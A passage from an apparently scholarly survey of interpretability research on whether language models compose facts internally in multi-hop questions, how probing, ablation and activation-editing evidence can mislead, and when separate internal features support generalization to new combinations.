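To find out how models reach their correct answers, Khandelwal and Pavlick used the *logit lens*, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. After the last layer, a transformer multiplies its final vector by an *unembedding matrix*, which turns the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies this last step early, to the residual stream after some middle layer $l$:

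$$p_l = \text{softmax}\big(\text{LayerNorm}(x_l)\,W_U\big)$$

Here $x_l$ is the vector after layer $l$, LayerNorm is the rescaling that the model normally applies before the last step, and $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix. The result is a probability for every token, as if the model had to answer at that layer. If "authentic" ranks first halfway through the network and "auténtico" ranks first at the end, the model apparently found the opposite of "bogus" and then translated that into Spanish.

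Khandelwal and Pavlick scored each value by its reciprocal rank, which is 1 for the top token, 1/2 for the second, and so on. At each layer they took the highest score among the tokens from the start of the input to the point where the answer begins. The lens ranks single tokens, so they used only the first token of each value and excluded examples in which two values began with the same token.

A network could also store a film's director in directions largely unrelated to the output vocabulary, where the logit lens would miss it. To check for this, the researchers inserted the model's states into a separate prompt that leads the model to repeat whatever token a state represents. This method, called a *patchscope*, gave broadly similar results. That makes it less likely that the lens simply failed to detect the missing middle values, though both methods test only for values that the model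 can express as a word.

### Two routes to the same kind of answer

Khandelwal and Pavlick analysed Llama 3 3B in detail on the 12 tasks that had at least ten examples where the model got every step and the combination right. When the task was to give the opposite of a word in Spanish, the English opposite rose to a clear peak in the middle layers before the Spanish word appeared, which they call *compositional* processing. When the task was to give the birth year of a film's director, no director became detectable at any layer before the year did, which they call *direct* processing.

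Similar tasks didn't always follow the same route. Adding 10 and then doubling has the same structure as adding 100 and then doubling, but a middle value was detectable in only one of the two. (The middle value didn't have to be the expected one. A model can also double first and then add 20 or 200, so Khandelwal and Pavlick counted the doubled number too.)

Most examples clearly followed one route or the other. In 82 percent of examples, the middle value either reached first or second place at some layer or never entered the top ten. The figure was between 77 and 85 percent in four other models. Because this figure combines both extremes, it shows that the routes are distinct but doesn't measure how often the model takes each one. For some tasks, nearly all examples took the same route, while examples of adding 100 and doubling were spread much more evenly.

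Neither route was much more accurate than the other. Across tasks, the strength of the middle value explained only 22 percent of the variation in accuracy ($r^2 = 0.22$). Within single tasks, the middle value was often clearly present even when the model answered wrongly. It seemed weaker in wrong answers overall, probably because the right and wrong answers came from different mixes of tasks. A model can therefore find the author and still give the wrong year. It can also give the right year without any sign of the author.

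### When one shift is enough

Khandelwal and Pavlick suspected that the route depends on how the model's vectors for inputs and answers are arranged. In the parallelogram test, one fixed step leads from "king" to "queen" and from "man" to "woman". If one fixed step $t$ led from every film to its director's birth year, the model could add $t$ and would never need the director:

$$u\big(g(f(x))\big) \approx e(x) + t$$

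Here $e(x)$ is the input's vector as it enters the network, and $u$ is the answer's vector in the unembedding matrix. For each task, they found the best $t$ on 100 examples, then used cosine similarity to measure how closely it predicted the answers' vectors on the rest.

The better a single shift fitted a task, the weaker the middle value was, with $r^2 = 0.65$ in the main model and an average of 0.66 over five models. The relationship is strong, but it rests on 12 tasks in the main model, and $r^2$ fell to 0.30 when a patchscope replaced the logit lens. A high cosine similarity also doesn't guarantee that the shift identifies the right answer. If the vectors for different years are similar, a shift that ends up near one year will be near many of them. The correlation could then partly reflect the kind of answer a task requires.

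Khandelwal and Pavlick hypothesize that training may give a model a ready-made representation of some relations, including some that people would divide in two, and that the model may compose only the relations it has no such representation for. Llama 3 would then represent "director's birth year" as a single relation. This differs from memorizing a list of films and years, because the same shift applies to films that weren't used to fit it. But a single relation can't be recombined as two separate steps can. A model that could get from films to directors and from people to birth years could reuse the first step to find a director's nationality and the second to find a singer's birth year.

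### Moving a middle value between tasks

The logit lens only shows that a value is readable, so Khandelwal and Pavlick also tested whether the model uses it. They chose pairs of tasks with the same first step, such as giving a word's opposite in Spanish and giving it in German. While the model processed one word for the German task, they copied a single state from the place where the middle value was strongest. They then inserted that state while the model processed a different word for the Spanish task.

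Suppose the German input is "excessive", whose opposite is "insufficient", and the Spanish input is "bogus". If the copied state carries "insufficient" and later layers use it, the model should shift from "auténtico" towards the Spanish for "insufficient". In the tasks with opposites, the score for the original answer fell by 0.95 on average, and the score for the predicted answer rose by 0.20. The score for the same answer in German rose slightly more, by 0.24.

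The rise in the predicted Spanish answer is good evidence that the model uses the middle value, because that word answers neither of the original problems. But the swap mostly removed the old answer rather than producing the new one, and the rise in the German word means that the copied state also contained either the finished German answer or the instruction to use German. The effects were smaller for companies' headquarters and chief executives, though still larger where a middle value was detectable than where it wasn't. In the arithmetic tasks, the insertion mainly made the model give the other problem's final answer, as would happen if the state already contained that answer. The causal evidence is therefore reasonably strong for opposites and weak for the other tasks.

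### Why a model can find the author and miss the year

Earlier studies more consistently found a middle value, possibly because their prompts described it. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, used 45,595 prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". Unlike a bare list of inputs and answers, this prompt gives a model a natural place to work out the middle value, Stevie Wonder, at the words "the singer of 'Superstition'".

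They tested the two steps separately in three sizes of LLaMA-2. For the first, they replaced "Thriller" with "Superstition" and checked whether the logit lens gave "Stevie" a higher probability. It did in up to 71 percent of cases in the 7B model and 78 percent in the 70B model, compared with 50 percent by chance. For the second, they slightly shifted the model's state in the direction that most increased the probability of "Stevie" and checked whether the model's predictions became more like those for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". This worked in up to 64 percent of cases in the 7B model and 61 percent in the 70B model. Both tests succeeded in about 40 percent of cases, compared with 25 percent by chance.

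Larger models got better at identifying the singer but not at using the singer to find the mother. Yang and colleagues suggest that this could be why Press and colleagues found that the gap was no smaller in larger models. Results also varied widely between kinds of question. Yang and colleagues found strong evidence for both steps in up to 23 percent of the 52 kinds they tried, such as questions about the national anthem of a country identified by its president.

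Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, proposed a reason for the weak second step. They used questions such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" and discarded those that a model could answer from an incomplete version, such as "The spouse of Imagine is". They then inserted the model's states into a prompt that makes the model describe the entity each state represents. In LLaMA 2 13B, which has 40 layers, the middle answer, John Lennon, first became readable at the word "Imagine" around layer 8 on average. The final answer, Yoko Ono, became readable at the end of the prompt around layer 17.

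This order fits two-step reasoning, but the first step can finish too late for the second, because a transformer passes through its layers only once. If the early layers hold the fact about Lennon's wife and the model identifies Lennon after them, it has already passed the layers it needs. Biran and colleagues tested this with *back-patching*, which copies a state from a later layer into an earlier one and lets the model continue from there. On questions that the models had got wrong despite having both facts, at least one choice of layers produced the right answer in 32 to 66 percent of cases, depending on the model and the token.

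Those figures are upper limits, because a question counted as repaired if any pair of a later and an earlier layer worked. A 40-layer model has 780 such pairs, so some of the repairs may be luck. Still, many of these models evidently had what they needed to answer and failed because of where in the network the steps took place. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) describes this as a wider pattern, in which models retrieve the middle value correctly but their higher layers often don't use it.

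### From Dallas to Austin by way of Texas

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) traced one such question in much more detail in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They gave the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku model the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completes with "Austin". They built a *replacement model*, which approximates Claude's MLP layers with 30 million features that are easier to interpret than neurons. They used it to draw an *attribution graph*, a map of which features increase the activity of which others for one prompt.

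In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for the word "capital" to promote "Austin". A second path led from the Dallas features to "Austin" without going through the Texas features. The two routes that Khandelwal and Pavlick distinguish can therefore operate at the same time on one question, so detecting a middle value doesn't mean that the whole answer depends on it.

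The graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it on Claude itself. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features and made Claude name other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" features left Texas almost unchanged but weakened a separate group of features that prompt Claude to name a capital. When the researchers suppressed that group directly, Claude completed the sentence with something other than a capital. When they replaced the Texas features with California features from a prompt about Oakland, Claude answered "Sacramento". It had applied its "capital of" step to a middle value from another context, a small but clear case of recombination. Replacement features for places other than US states sometimes had to be stronger to change the answer.

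This is much cleaner evidence than the average effects of swapping opposites, but it concerns a single, carefully chosen question. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they present their cases as proof that a mechanism exists, not that it is common. In 2026, Anthropic reported a more general finding about a set of internal representations it calls the J-space. Once "France" is active there, Claude can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. One middle value can then serve several second steps, which the direct route doesn't allow.

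### How far newer models have closed the gap

Models can easily pass tests on well-known facts without working out the middle step. If a song and its singer's mother often appear in the same articles, a model may link them without identifying the singer. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024), a follow-up by Yang and colleagues, excluded questions whose starting point and answer might have appeared together in training. The best models still combined the facts 80 percent of the time when the middle value was a country, but only 5 percent when it was a year.

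Another way to avoid the problem is to use invented facts, which no article can have mentioned. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) describes fine-tuning models on such facts. But models are much worse at combining facts from fine-tuning than facts from their original training, so these tests may underestimate the models' ability to do this.

In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) returned to real facts but combined unrelated ones, as in "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" The models had to answer immediately, without written reasoning. Always giving the most common answer would be right less than 5 percent of the time.

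| Model | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

On four-step questions, every model scored at or near chance. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro got these scores with *filler tokens*, the numbers from 1 to 300, placed after the question. The numbers contain no information about the answer but give the model more positions to compute at. Without them, Gemini's accuracy was 46 percent on two-step questions and 18 percent on three-step questions.

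Few of the failures come from not knowing the facts. Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, got 99.7 percent of the single steps right and 96.8 percent of the full questions when it could reason in writing. If Gemini 3 Pro knows the facts about as well, the gap between what it knows and what it gets right on two-step questions is roughly 40 percent. Gemini's reasoning can't be switched off completely, so Greenblatt counted any answer that came with reasoning as wrong. Greenblatt puts the chance that hidden reasoning significantly inflated the scores at a little under 10 percent.

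Retrieving facts from the weights seems to be a large part of the difficulty. When Greenblatt put tables of all the relevant facts in the prompt and repeated the problem, Claude Opus 4.5 answered every two-step and three-step question correctly. Smaller models struggle even when the facts are in the prompt. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models of up to 8 billion parameters on prompts containing three people's birth years and a list of which other people were born in the same years. The models had to give the birth year of one of those others. Models that were almost perfect on the one-step version mostly stayed near the 33 percent expected from guessing. Only the 8-billion-parameter transformers reached about 50 percent, and they lost most of that advantage when unrelated text came before the question.

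By late 2026, the best models could handle longer chains of steps. Subramani's *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* compared two OpenAI models on 24 handwritten prompts that told them to answer immediately. One series of prompts asks for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. A city's airport is named after the inventor, and each version of the prompt identifies the city less directly.

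| How the question identifies the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The national capital farthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, but with "the longest river flowing through Ulm" for the Danube | 62% | 4% |
| The same, but with "the birth city of Albert Einstein" for Ulm | 20% | 0% |

Einstein's birthplace is well known, yet Astra's accuracy fell from 62 to 20 percent when it also had to recall that fact. A few of the correct answers could be guesses, since most surnames have between four and ten letters. Subramani puts Astra's limit at about four or five steps when some of the facts are fairly rare, and Sol's at two or three. The study is informal, with 20 or 50 attempts per question, and nobody checked whether Astra knew each fact separately, so we can't calculate a compositionality gap from it. But it leaves little doubt that a model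 can now answer questions with more than two steps without writing anything down.

Astra's design may be part of the reason. According to press reports, it is a *looped* transformer, which sends its activations through the same layers more than once. Subramani suggests that this gives the model several chances to retrieve facts stored in early layers. Back-patching gave older models a similar second chance. But the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka points out that reusing layers adds hidden computation just as extra layers do, so a larger model without loops might improve in the same way. OpenAI attributes the improvement to Astra's greater intelligence, not to its loops. Testing the two explanations would require comparing a looped and an unlooped model with the same training and amount of computation.

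## How can such evidence mislead?

Probes, masks, ablations and activation edits can all point to parts that a network doesn't have, or has but doesn't use. Researchers have obtained convincing results from networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Most of these errors have known causes, but a safeguard that works for one method may be useless for another.

### What a claim of decomposition has to establish

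To show that a language model handles grammatical number as a separate part, researchers need evidence that they can read the number from the model's activations, that the model uses it, that changing it does not affect other features, and that the same part works in new contexts.

Reading and use correspond to two conditions that, according to Millière and Buckner, philosophers commonly place on any representation. The *information condition* requires an internal state to carry reliable information about a feature, and the *use condition* requires that information to guide what the system does next. A system can meet both conditions without composing features. For example, a template matcher could have one pattern for blue circles and an unrelated pattern for blue squares. A probe could learn to read "blue" from both patterns, and the system might use both to name colours, but it would have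 no part for blue that it could apply to a triangle.

The table shows what a positive result from each method is evidence for.

| Method | Researchers can read the feature | The network uses it | Other features stay the same | The part works in a new context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Yes | No | No | Only if tested on new contexts |
| Additive fit that predicts left-out combinations | Yes | No | No | Yes, for states but not for behaviour |
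| Ablation | No | Yes, unless the damage is general | Only if researchers check other behaviour | No |
| Mask search followed by ablation | Yes, from the subnetwork's answers | Yes, with the same exception | Yes, for the other subtask | No |
| Edit taken from the same context | No | Partly | Only if researchers check | No |
| Edit taken from other contexts | No | Partly | Only if researchers check | Yes |

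Edits are only partial evidence of use because they can change the output by a route that the network doesn't normally take.

A representation should also be capable of being wrong. Millière and Buckner give the example of a frog whose neurons respond to flies and occasionally to bees. If the neurons represented whatever sets them off, they would represent "fly or bee" and could never be wrong. Many theories therefore appeal to function, and say the neurons represent flies because evolution selected them to detect flies. For a language model, training would play the role of evolution.

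This suggests a test that uses the model's mistakes. Suppose a model writes a plural verb after a singular subject. If a probe reads "plural" from its activations, and shifting them towards "singular" corrects the verb, then the model probably represented the subject as plural and applied the agreement rule correctly. Approximate composition predicts errors like this, where one part is wrong and the rest of the processing is sound.

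### When the probe does the work

A probe can learn a task by itself. Suppose researchers train one to read parts of speech from a network's activations. The activations for "dog" nearly always identify the word, so a flexible probe can memorize that "dog" is a noun, "eat" is a verb, and so on. Its accuracy would then come from memorization rather than from anything the network had computed about parts of speech.

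In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed *control tasks* to measure this. They gave every word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. No network could have learned these labels in training, so a probe that predicts them must have memorized them. A probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Suppose one probe scores 95 percent on parts of speech and 90 percent on random labels, for a selectivity of 5 points, while another scores 92 and 60 percent, for a selectivity of 32. The second probe's result is more informative even though its accuracy is lower. A control task should expose probes like the nonlinear ones that found remainders Lepori and colleagues' network did not need to compute.

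Control tasks don't show whether the information was already in the input. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) tests for this by running the same probe on untrained networks. Its title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis linked activity in the salmon's brain to the emotions in the photographs because it didn't correct for testing many locations.

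In one experiment, linear probes used the activations of the language model BERT to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The probes did much better than guessing at every layer, but they did not do significantly better at any layer than probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. When probes classified words by part of speech, only those on BERT's middle layers beat the probes on the random copies. Probes on the random copies probably work because random layers scramble word vectors without destroying them, so a probe can still detect words such as "terrible".

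BERT may still have information about sentiment and parts of speech, but much of what the probe reads was available from the words alone, and only the improvement over random networks is evidence of something BERT computes. In a third experiment, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names in Pythia-160m. The network's input vectors for the names already gave an $R^2$ of about 0.45. Randomized layers lowered this to about 0.38 by the last layer, while the trained layers raised it slightly. The trained layers therefore do add geographical information, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

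### Two routes to one answer

A mask search can build a working subnetwork out of weights that training never organized for the task, which is why Lepori and colleagues repeated theirs on random networks. But even when every weight in a subnetwork does real work, the search may misdescribe the mechanism. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example. An input $X$ is 0 or 1, two internal units copy it, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1:

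$$A = X, \qquad B = X, \qquad Y = A \text{ or } B$$

A subnetwork with only $A$, only $B$, or both gives the right output for both inputs. The one with both units is the correct description, but a penalty on size, like the one in most mask searches, rules it out. The search then has no basis for choosing between $A$ and $B$, so the result depends on chance. Ablating one unit at a time can also mislead, because the other unit takes over and the output doesn't change. A researcher might conclude that neither matters.

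Setting a unit to a value it wouldn't normally have solves the problem. If $X$ is 0 and we force $A$ to be 1, the output becomes 1, but someone who thought only $B$ mattered would have predicted 0. Forcing $B$ to be 1 refutes the opposite theory in the same way. In a large network, however, backup routes may operate only on some inputs, and nobody knows in advance which interventions would expose them. Language models do have such routes. In a 2023 study, when researchers removed important components, others compensated, which the study named the "hydra effect".

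Ablation can also exaggerate a part's importance by putting the network into a state that no input produces. For example, a neuron's output might always be between 9 and 11, and the next layer might subtract 10 from it. The neuron carries little information, but if its output is set to zero, the subtraction yields −10 instead of a number near zero, and all later computation may fail. Replacing the output with its average, as Mondorf and colleagues did, would do almost no harm.

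Replacing neurons with their averages can still give the network a combination it never encounters. If two neurons are both 1 half the time and both −1 the other half, their averages are both zero. Using values from a real input avoids this problem if researchers replace both neurons together, but not if they replace only one. An ablation result is most convincing when the damage is specific, because general disruption would probably affect more than one behaviour. When Lepori and colleagues deleted GPT-2's circuit for subject number, little changed besides the number of the verb.

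### The dormant-pathway dispute

An edit can produce exactly the predicted answer and still be misleading. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrated this with a network that copies its input $x$ to its output $y$ through three hidden units:

$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad y = 0\cdot h_1 + 2\cdot h_2 + 1\cdot h_3 = x$$

The signal travels through $h_3$. The unit $h_1$ varies with the input but has no effect on the output, so it is *disconnected*. The unit $h_2$ would affect the output but is always zero, so it is *dormant*.

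Suppose the input is 1 and a researcher wants the network to behave as if it were 5. The hidden states for these inputs are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). The researcher swaps the activations along a direction that combines $h_1$ and $h_2$ equally. The two inputs differ by 4 in $h_1$ and not at all in $h_2$, so the swap adds 2 to each unit. The state becomes (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The edit produces the intended output even though $h_3$ still contains 1, because it uses information from $h_1$, which the network ignores, to activate $h_2$, which the network does not normally use.

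Makelov and colleagues argue that the same thing happens in GPT-2 Small. They used sentences that introduce two people, such as Mary and John, and end with "John gave a bottle of milk to", so the right continuation is "Mary". They searched for a direction that encodes whether the repeated name came first or second. Each MLP block in this model turns 3,072 hidden activations into 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 independent directions have no effect on the output, which leaves many opportunities for an edit like the one above. Editing along the direction they found in layer 8's MLP reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7 percent, but swapping *all* of the MLP's hidden activations didn't reduce it at all. When they removed the part of the direction that doesn't affect the MLP's output, the reduction was only 13.5 percent.

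A direction in the residual stream did much better. It reduced the preference by 140.7 percent, so the model usually came to prefer the wrong name. After a similar correction, the reduction was 127.5 percent. Makelov and colleagues therefore regard this direction as faithful to the model, and they don't reject edits in general.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who developed distributed alignment search, the method behind these directions, object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) that the test for an illusion also classifies the correct answer as one. In the copying network, they took the direction of $h_3$ alone and removed the part that has no effect on the output. Swapping along what remained changed the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, a loss of 80 percent of the effect.

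This objection is weaker than it looks, because it depends on leaving the remaining vector at its reduced length. If we rescale the vector to length 1, as Makelov and colleagues' formula requires, the output is 5 again. But the misleading direction also gives 5 after the same rescaling, so the test can't distinguish the two directions in a network with only one output. Makelov and colleagues say the labels "misleading" and "faithful" are somewhat artificial here, since describing the hidden units with rotated axes would turn the misleading direction into the faithful one. They think we can't choose the axes this freely in a large model, because the new axes would have to mix separate components.

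Wu and colleagues are more persuasive about the experiments. The direction in GPT-2's MLP changed the model's answer only 4.2 percent of the time, and they take this to mean that the search found nothing. They point out that the model's preference for the right name can shrink by half without changing its answer, as when the probability of that name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues reply that several components usually share a task, so one that moves the preference halfway matters even if it can't change the answer by itself. Wu and colleagues also criticize an experiment on facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, in which each direction was fitted to a single pair of facts and never tried on others. A direction fitted that way may only insert one particular answer.

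The dispute is partly about whether to call such directions illusions or facts about a network's geometry. An edit can succeed by a route the network doesn't normally use, and this matters more for claims about composition. The risk is highest when a search picks a direction for its effect on the output, especially inside an MLP. It is lower for Christensen and colleagues' edits to coding models, which were differences between average states on ordinary prompts. Nobody tuned those vectors to produce the right program, so they could contain a dormant route only by accident.

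### Matching almost any network to almost any algorithm

Distributed alignment search normally looks for straight directions in the activations. Allowing nonlinear maps could help it find variables that a network stores in a more complicated way. But Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly mild assumptions, the method can match any network to any algorithm that gives the same answers if there is no limit on the map.

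As a simplified example, suppose a network has memorized whether $a+b$ is odd or even for a list of number pairs, and never checks whether $a$ is odd. A researcher wants to show that it does check, by swapping the variable "whether $a$ is odd" between inputs and getting the answers that an algorithm using it would give.

The researcher first gives every internal state a new label of two numbers. The state for the 37th pair is labeled (37, 37), and the state for the 52nd is labeled (52, 52). Either number alone identifies the pair, so the researcher can declare that the first number stands for "whether $a$ is odd" and look up the answer for each pair in a table.

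The researcher then swaps the first number of the 37th pair for that of the 52nd, which gives (52, 37). No input produces this label, because the two numbers always match in ordinary use, so the map can assign it to any unused internal state. The algorithm determines what the answer should be when "whether $a$ is odd" comes from one pair and the rest comes from the other. If the answer should be "even", the researcher assigns (52, 37) to a state that makes the network answer "even". Once the researcher has done this for every possible mixture, all the swaps succeed, because the arithmetic is built into the map and the network only has to produce the answer that each chosen state leads to.

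The actual proof does this layer by layer with the numbers in the network's activations. It assumes that the network gives the right answers, that different inputs have different states at every layer, that each possible answer can be reached from some state at every layer, and that the network has enough neurons to match the algorithm's steps. It also assumes that the inputs can be listed, as texts can. Even if the list is infinite, there are far more possible states than inputs, so the map always has unused states available.

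In the experiment on $a^2-b^2$, linear swaps worked for the squares but almost never for the sum and difference, which is how the researchers could tell the two methods apart. With unlimited maps, swaps could work 100 percent of the time for both methods, and the experiment would no longer distinguish them.

Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps to check that they aren't only a theoretical possibility. The 
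experiments used sentences about two people, as in the GPT-2 experiments, and Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. Nonlinear maps matched the algorithm almost perfectly to models with random weights, and also succeeded on small trained models that can't do the task. For the largest model, a complex map worked throughout training, even though the model only began to learn the task around step 3,000. A linear map was nearly perfect only for the fully trained model.

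The simplest response is to require linear maps, but this needs a justification. Researchers have found that some models represent the days of the week in a circle and numbers along a helix, so not everything lies along a straight direction. Sutter and colleagues are inclined to trust the linear maps here because their success followed the model's own performance more closely, but they say they can't justify this formally. Linear maps also occasionally did better than the model, which suggests that even they can learn some of the task.

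Testing a map on new material is a better safeguard if the material is different enough. The nonlinear maps worked on new sentences with familiar names, so an ordinary test set didn't reveal the problem. They mostly failed when the names were new too. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists for a given set of inputs, but not that anyone could learn it from some of those inputs and apply it to the rest. An edit that adds one fixed vector to many different states is far more constrained than these maps, because it shifts every mixture in the same way.

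### Can a list of features describe a network?

Even if researchers identify many features correctly, the features may not add up to a description of the network. According to the *strong feature hypothesis*, everything a network computes with is a direction in its activations, each direction has one meaning that people can understand, and a long enough list of these directions would explain the whole network. There is good evidence for the weaker claim that networks represent *many* features as directions, but it doesn't establish the strong hypothesis.

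A longer list of features can hide composition. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes with six directions, and combines one of each for every object. A sparse autoencoder with room for nine features might instead learn one for each combination, such as "blue circle". It could then describe each object with one active feature instead of two, and its training rewards using fewer active features. Someone reading the list would wrongly conclude that the network stores a template for each combination. With enough room, the autoencoder could learn a separate feature for every input, and the list would then contain whole inputs rather than the parts the network combines.

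Some parts of a computation also make no sense in isolation. A program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, but the inputs for which the counter is at 4 may have nothing else in common. A researcher who tried to label a feature representing that count from the passages that activate it would probably fail. Other features are easy to label, but their labels explain little. A feature that is active on Arabic text might respond to the alphabet or to the grammar, and the label "Arabic" doesn't distinguish between the two.

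The most basic objection is that a system can represent something without storing it anywhere in particular. A chess program might select a move because it has searched 200 moves ahead. It may record the move, but it has no feature for the reason, which is spread over the whole search. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this kind of representation *tacit*. Some tacit representation seems unavoidable, because a system that needed a stored rule to apply each of its stored rules would need infinitely many.

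A defender of the hypothesis could allow features that people can't understand, or features with several dimensions, such as the circle of weekdays, but this makes the hypothesis harder to refute as well as more plausible. Approximate composition doesn't depend on the hypothesis, since a network can separate and reuse some features while doing much of its computation in other ways. For the same reason, a successful edit doesn't show that the rest of the computation uses features. Christensen and colleagues found reusable vectors for functions and programming languages, but the process that turns these vectors into a working program might not divide into features.

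### Controls for a convincing study

A study can rule out many of these errors by repeating its whole analysis on random networks. If $k$ out of $B$ random networks score at least as well as the trained one, the probability of such a result by chance is estimated as

$$p = \frac{1+k}{B+1}$$

Twenty random networks are enough to get below the usual significance threshold of 0.05, as long as none of them scores as high as the trained network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends choosing the comparison to fit the question. Randomizing everything except the word vectors shows what the words alone provide, and randomizing one block shows what that block adds. Neither requires training a new model. Uselis and colleagues (2026) used a random baseline for their additive fits to image networks, and its highest scores matched those of the weakest trained networks.

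Random networks are less useful for testing edits made from average states. An untrained model can't write a program with or without an edit, so we would learn nothing from its failure. A better check is to install a *wrong* value and predict the exact mistake the model will make. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced Texas with California, Claude answered "Sacramento". Damage to the model alone wouldn't explain that answer. It is just as important to test edits that should *not* work. McCoy and colleagues (2026) tried edits designed for a different sentence structure, and Christensen and colleagues (2026) tried random ones.

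Testing on held-out combinations guards against both probes that memorize and maps that are too flexible, but the test must hold out whatever the method could have memorized. That meant the names for Sutter and colleagues' maps, and it would mean other facts for a direction fitted to one fact. Christensen and colleagues held out the target programming language, and McCoy and colleagues held out particular pairings of words and positions.

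Finally, researchers should try to fit rival decompositions with the same method and the same freedom, because two contradictory explanations can score equally well. If McCoy and colleagues had tested only grammatical roles, the good fit on simple sentences might have suggested that the full stop stores a grammatical analysis. They avoided this mistake by also testing simple word order, which fitted longer sentences better. When two incompatible decompositions score equally well, as $A$ and $B$ do in the example with two copying units, researchers should report both and look for an intervention for which the decompositions predict different results.

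## Do separate internal parts help with new combinations?

Separate internal parts help networks with new combinations, but they aren't enough alone. Lepori and colleagues showed that a network can learn separate parts, but left open whether such a network handles new combinations better. Later work suggests that this depends heavily on which combinations the network was trained on, and on whether its features combine by addition or can only be decoded. The evidence is good for simplified models and small vision networks, but much weaker for large language models, where few studies have measured both the parts and the behaviour.

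### What a model with fixed features can learn

In *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?*, Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024) studied *kernel models*, in which the representation is fixed and training adjusts only a weighted sum of it to produce an answer. They proved which new combinations such a model can handle when it already represents every feature separately. They assumed that the similarity of two inputs depends only on how many components they share, so a red circle is as similar to a blue circle as it is to a red square. They regard this as the best case for composition.

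The representation can respond to whole combinations as well as to single features. For a training input with components $z_1$ and $z_2$, the model's response is therefore

$$f = f_1(z_1) + f_2(z_2) + f_{12}(z_1,z_2)$$

The last term is a value for that exact combination, and it allows the model to learn any training set. But training never sets this value for combinations missing from the training set, so the response to a new pair is just $f_1(z_1)+f_2(z_2)$. With three or more components, the sum can also include values for smaller combinations that occurred in training. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this *conjunction-wise additivity*.

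Such a model can learn addition. If each symbol stands for a hidden number and the answer is the sum of two of these numbers, a model that has learned each symbol's value can add pairs it wasn't trained on.

Working out who belongs together is a task that it can't learn. Imagine two teams, one with members A, B and C and the other with D, E and F. The model should give a positive number for teammates and a negative number for opponents. In training it learns that A and B are teammates, as are B and C, D and E, and E and F, and that B and E are opponents. It follows that A and C are teammates, that D and F are too, and that A and F are opponents, as are D and C. But if none of these four pairs occurred in training, then

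$$f(A,C)+f(D,F) = f_1(A)+f_2(C)+f_1(D)+f_2(F) = f(A,F)+f(D,C)$$

The left side should be positive and the right side negative, so no choice of values gets all four pairs right. Ranking is possible, although it looks similar. A model that has learned from neighbouring pairs that Ann is taller than Bea, and Bea taller than Cleo, can give each person a height and subtract to compare Ann with Cleo.

### Memorization leak and shortcut bias

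A model can also fail at a task it could solve in principle. Lippl and Stachenfeld trained kernel models to add pairs of symbols worth −4 to 4. Every training pair included at least one symbol from a small set, such as the symbol for zero. The models got every training pair right but underestimated the sums of new pairs.

The cause is that gradient descent finds the solution with the smallest squared weights, which spreads the answer over everything available, including the value for the exact combination. For a new pair that share is missing, so the total is too small. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this a *memorization leak*. In a family of addition tasks, the model's answer is the true sum multiplied by

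$$m = \frac{pS}{1+(p-2)S}$$

Here $p$ is the number of symbols in the small set, and $S$ measures how strongly the representation encodes each single symbol. If the representation encodes no combinations, $S=0.5$, $m=1$ and nothing leaks. If $S=0.4$ and zero is the only symbol in the set, $m$ is about 0.67 and the model answers 4.7 for 3 + 4. The answer rises to 6.0 with three symbols in the set and 6.4 with five, so more varied training reduces the leak.

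*Shortcut bias* arises when an easier rule fits most of the training data. Suppose a model must sometimes judge whether an object's colour is warm and sometimes whether the object is round, and the training data includes no objects that are both cool-coloured and round.

| Object | Question about colour | Question about shape |
|---|---|---|
| Warm and round | Yes | Yes |
| Warm and angular | Yes | No |
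| Cool and angular | No | No |
| Cool and round (not in training) | No | Yes |

A model can get four of the six training cases right by answering "yes" to every colour question and "no" to every shape question. It can then memorize the two exceptions, but it will get both questions about cool, round objects wrong. In Lippl and Stachenfeld's version of this task, every kernel model scored either 100 percent or 0 percent on the missing combinations, depending on details such as the network's depth.

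The deeper a network with random weights is, the more strongly its representation encodes whole combinations relative to single features. In the limit of infinite depth, it encodes only whole combinations, and a model that uses it becomes a lookup table, which is pure template matching.

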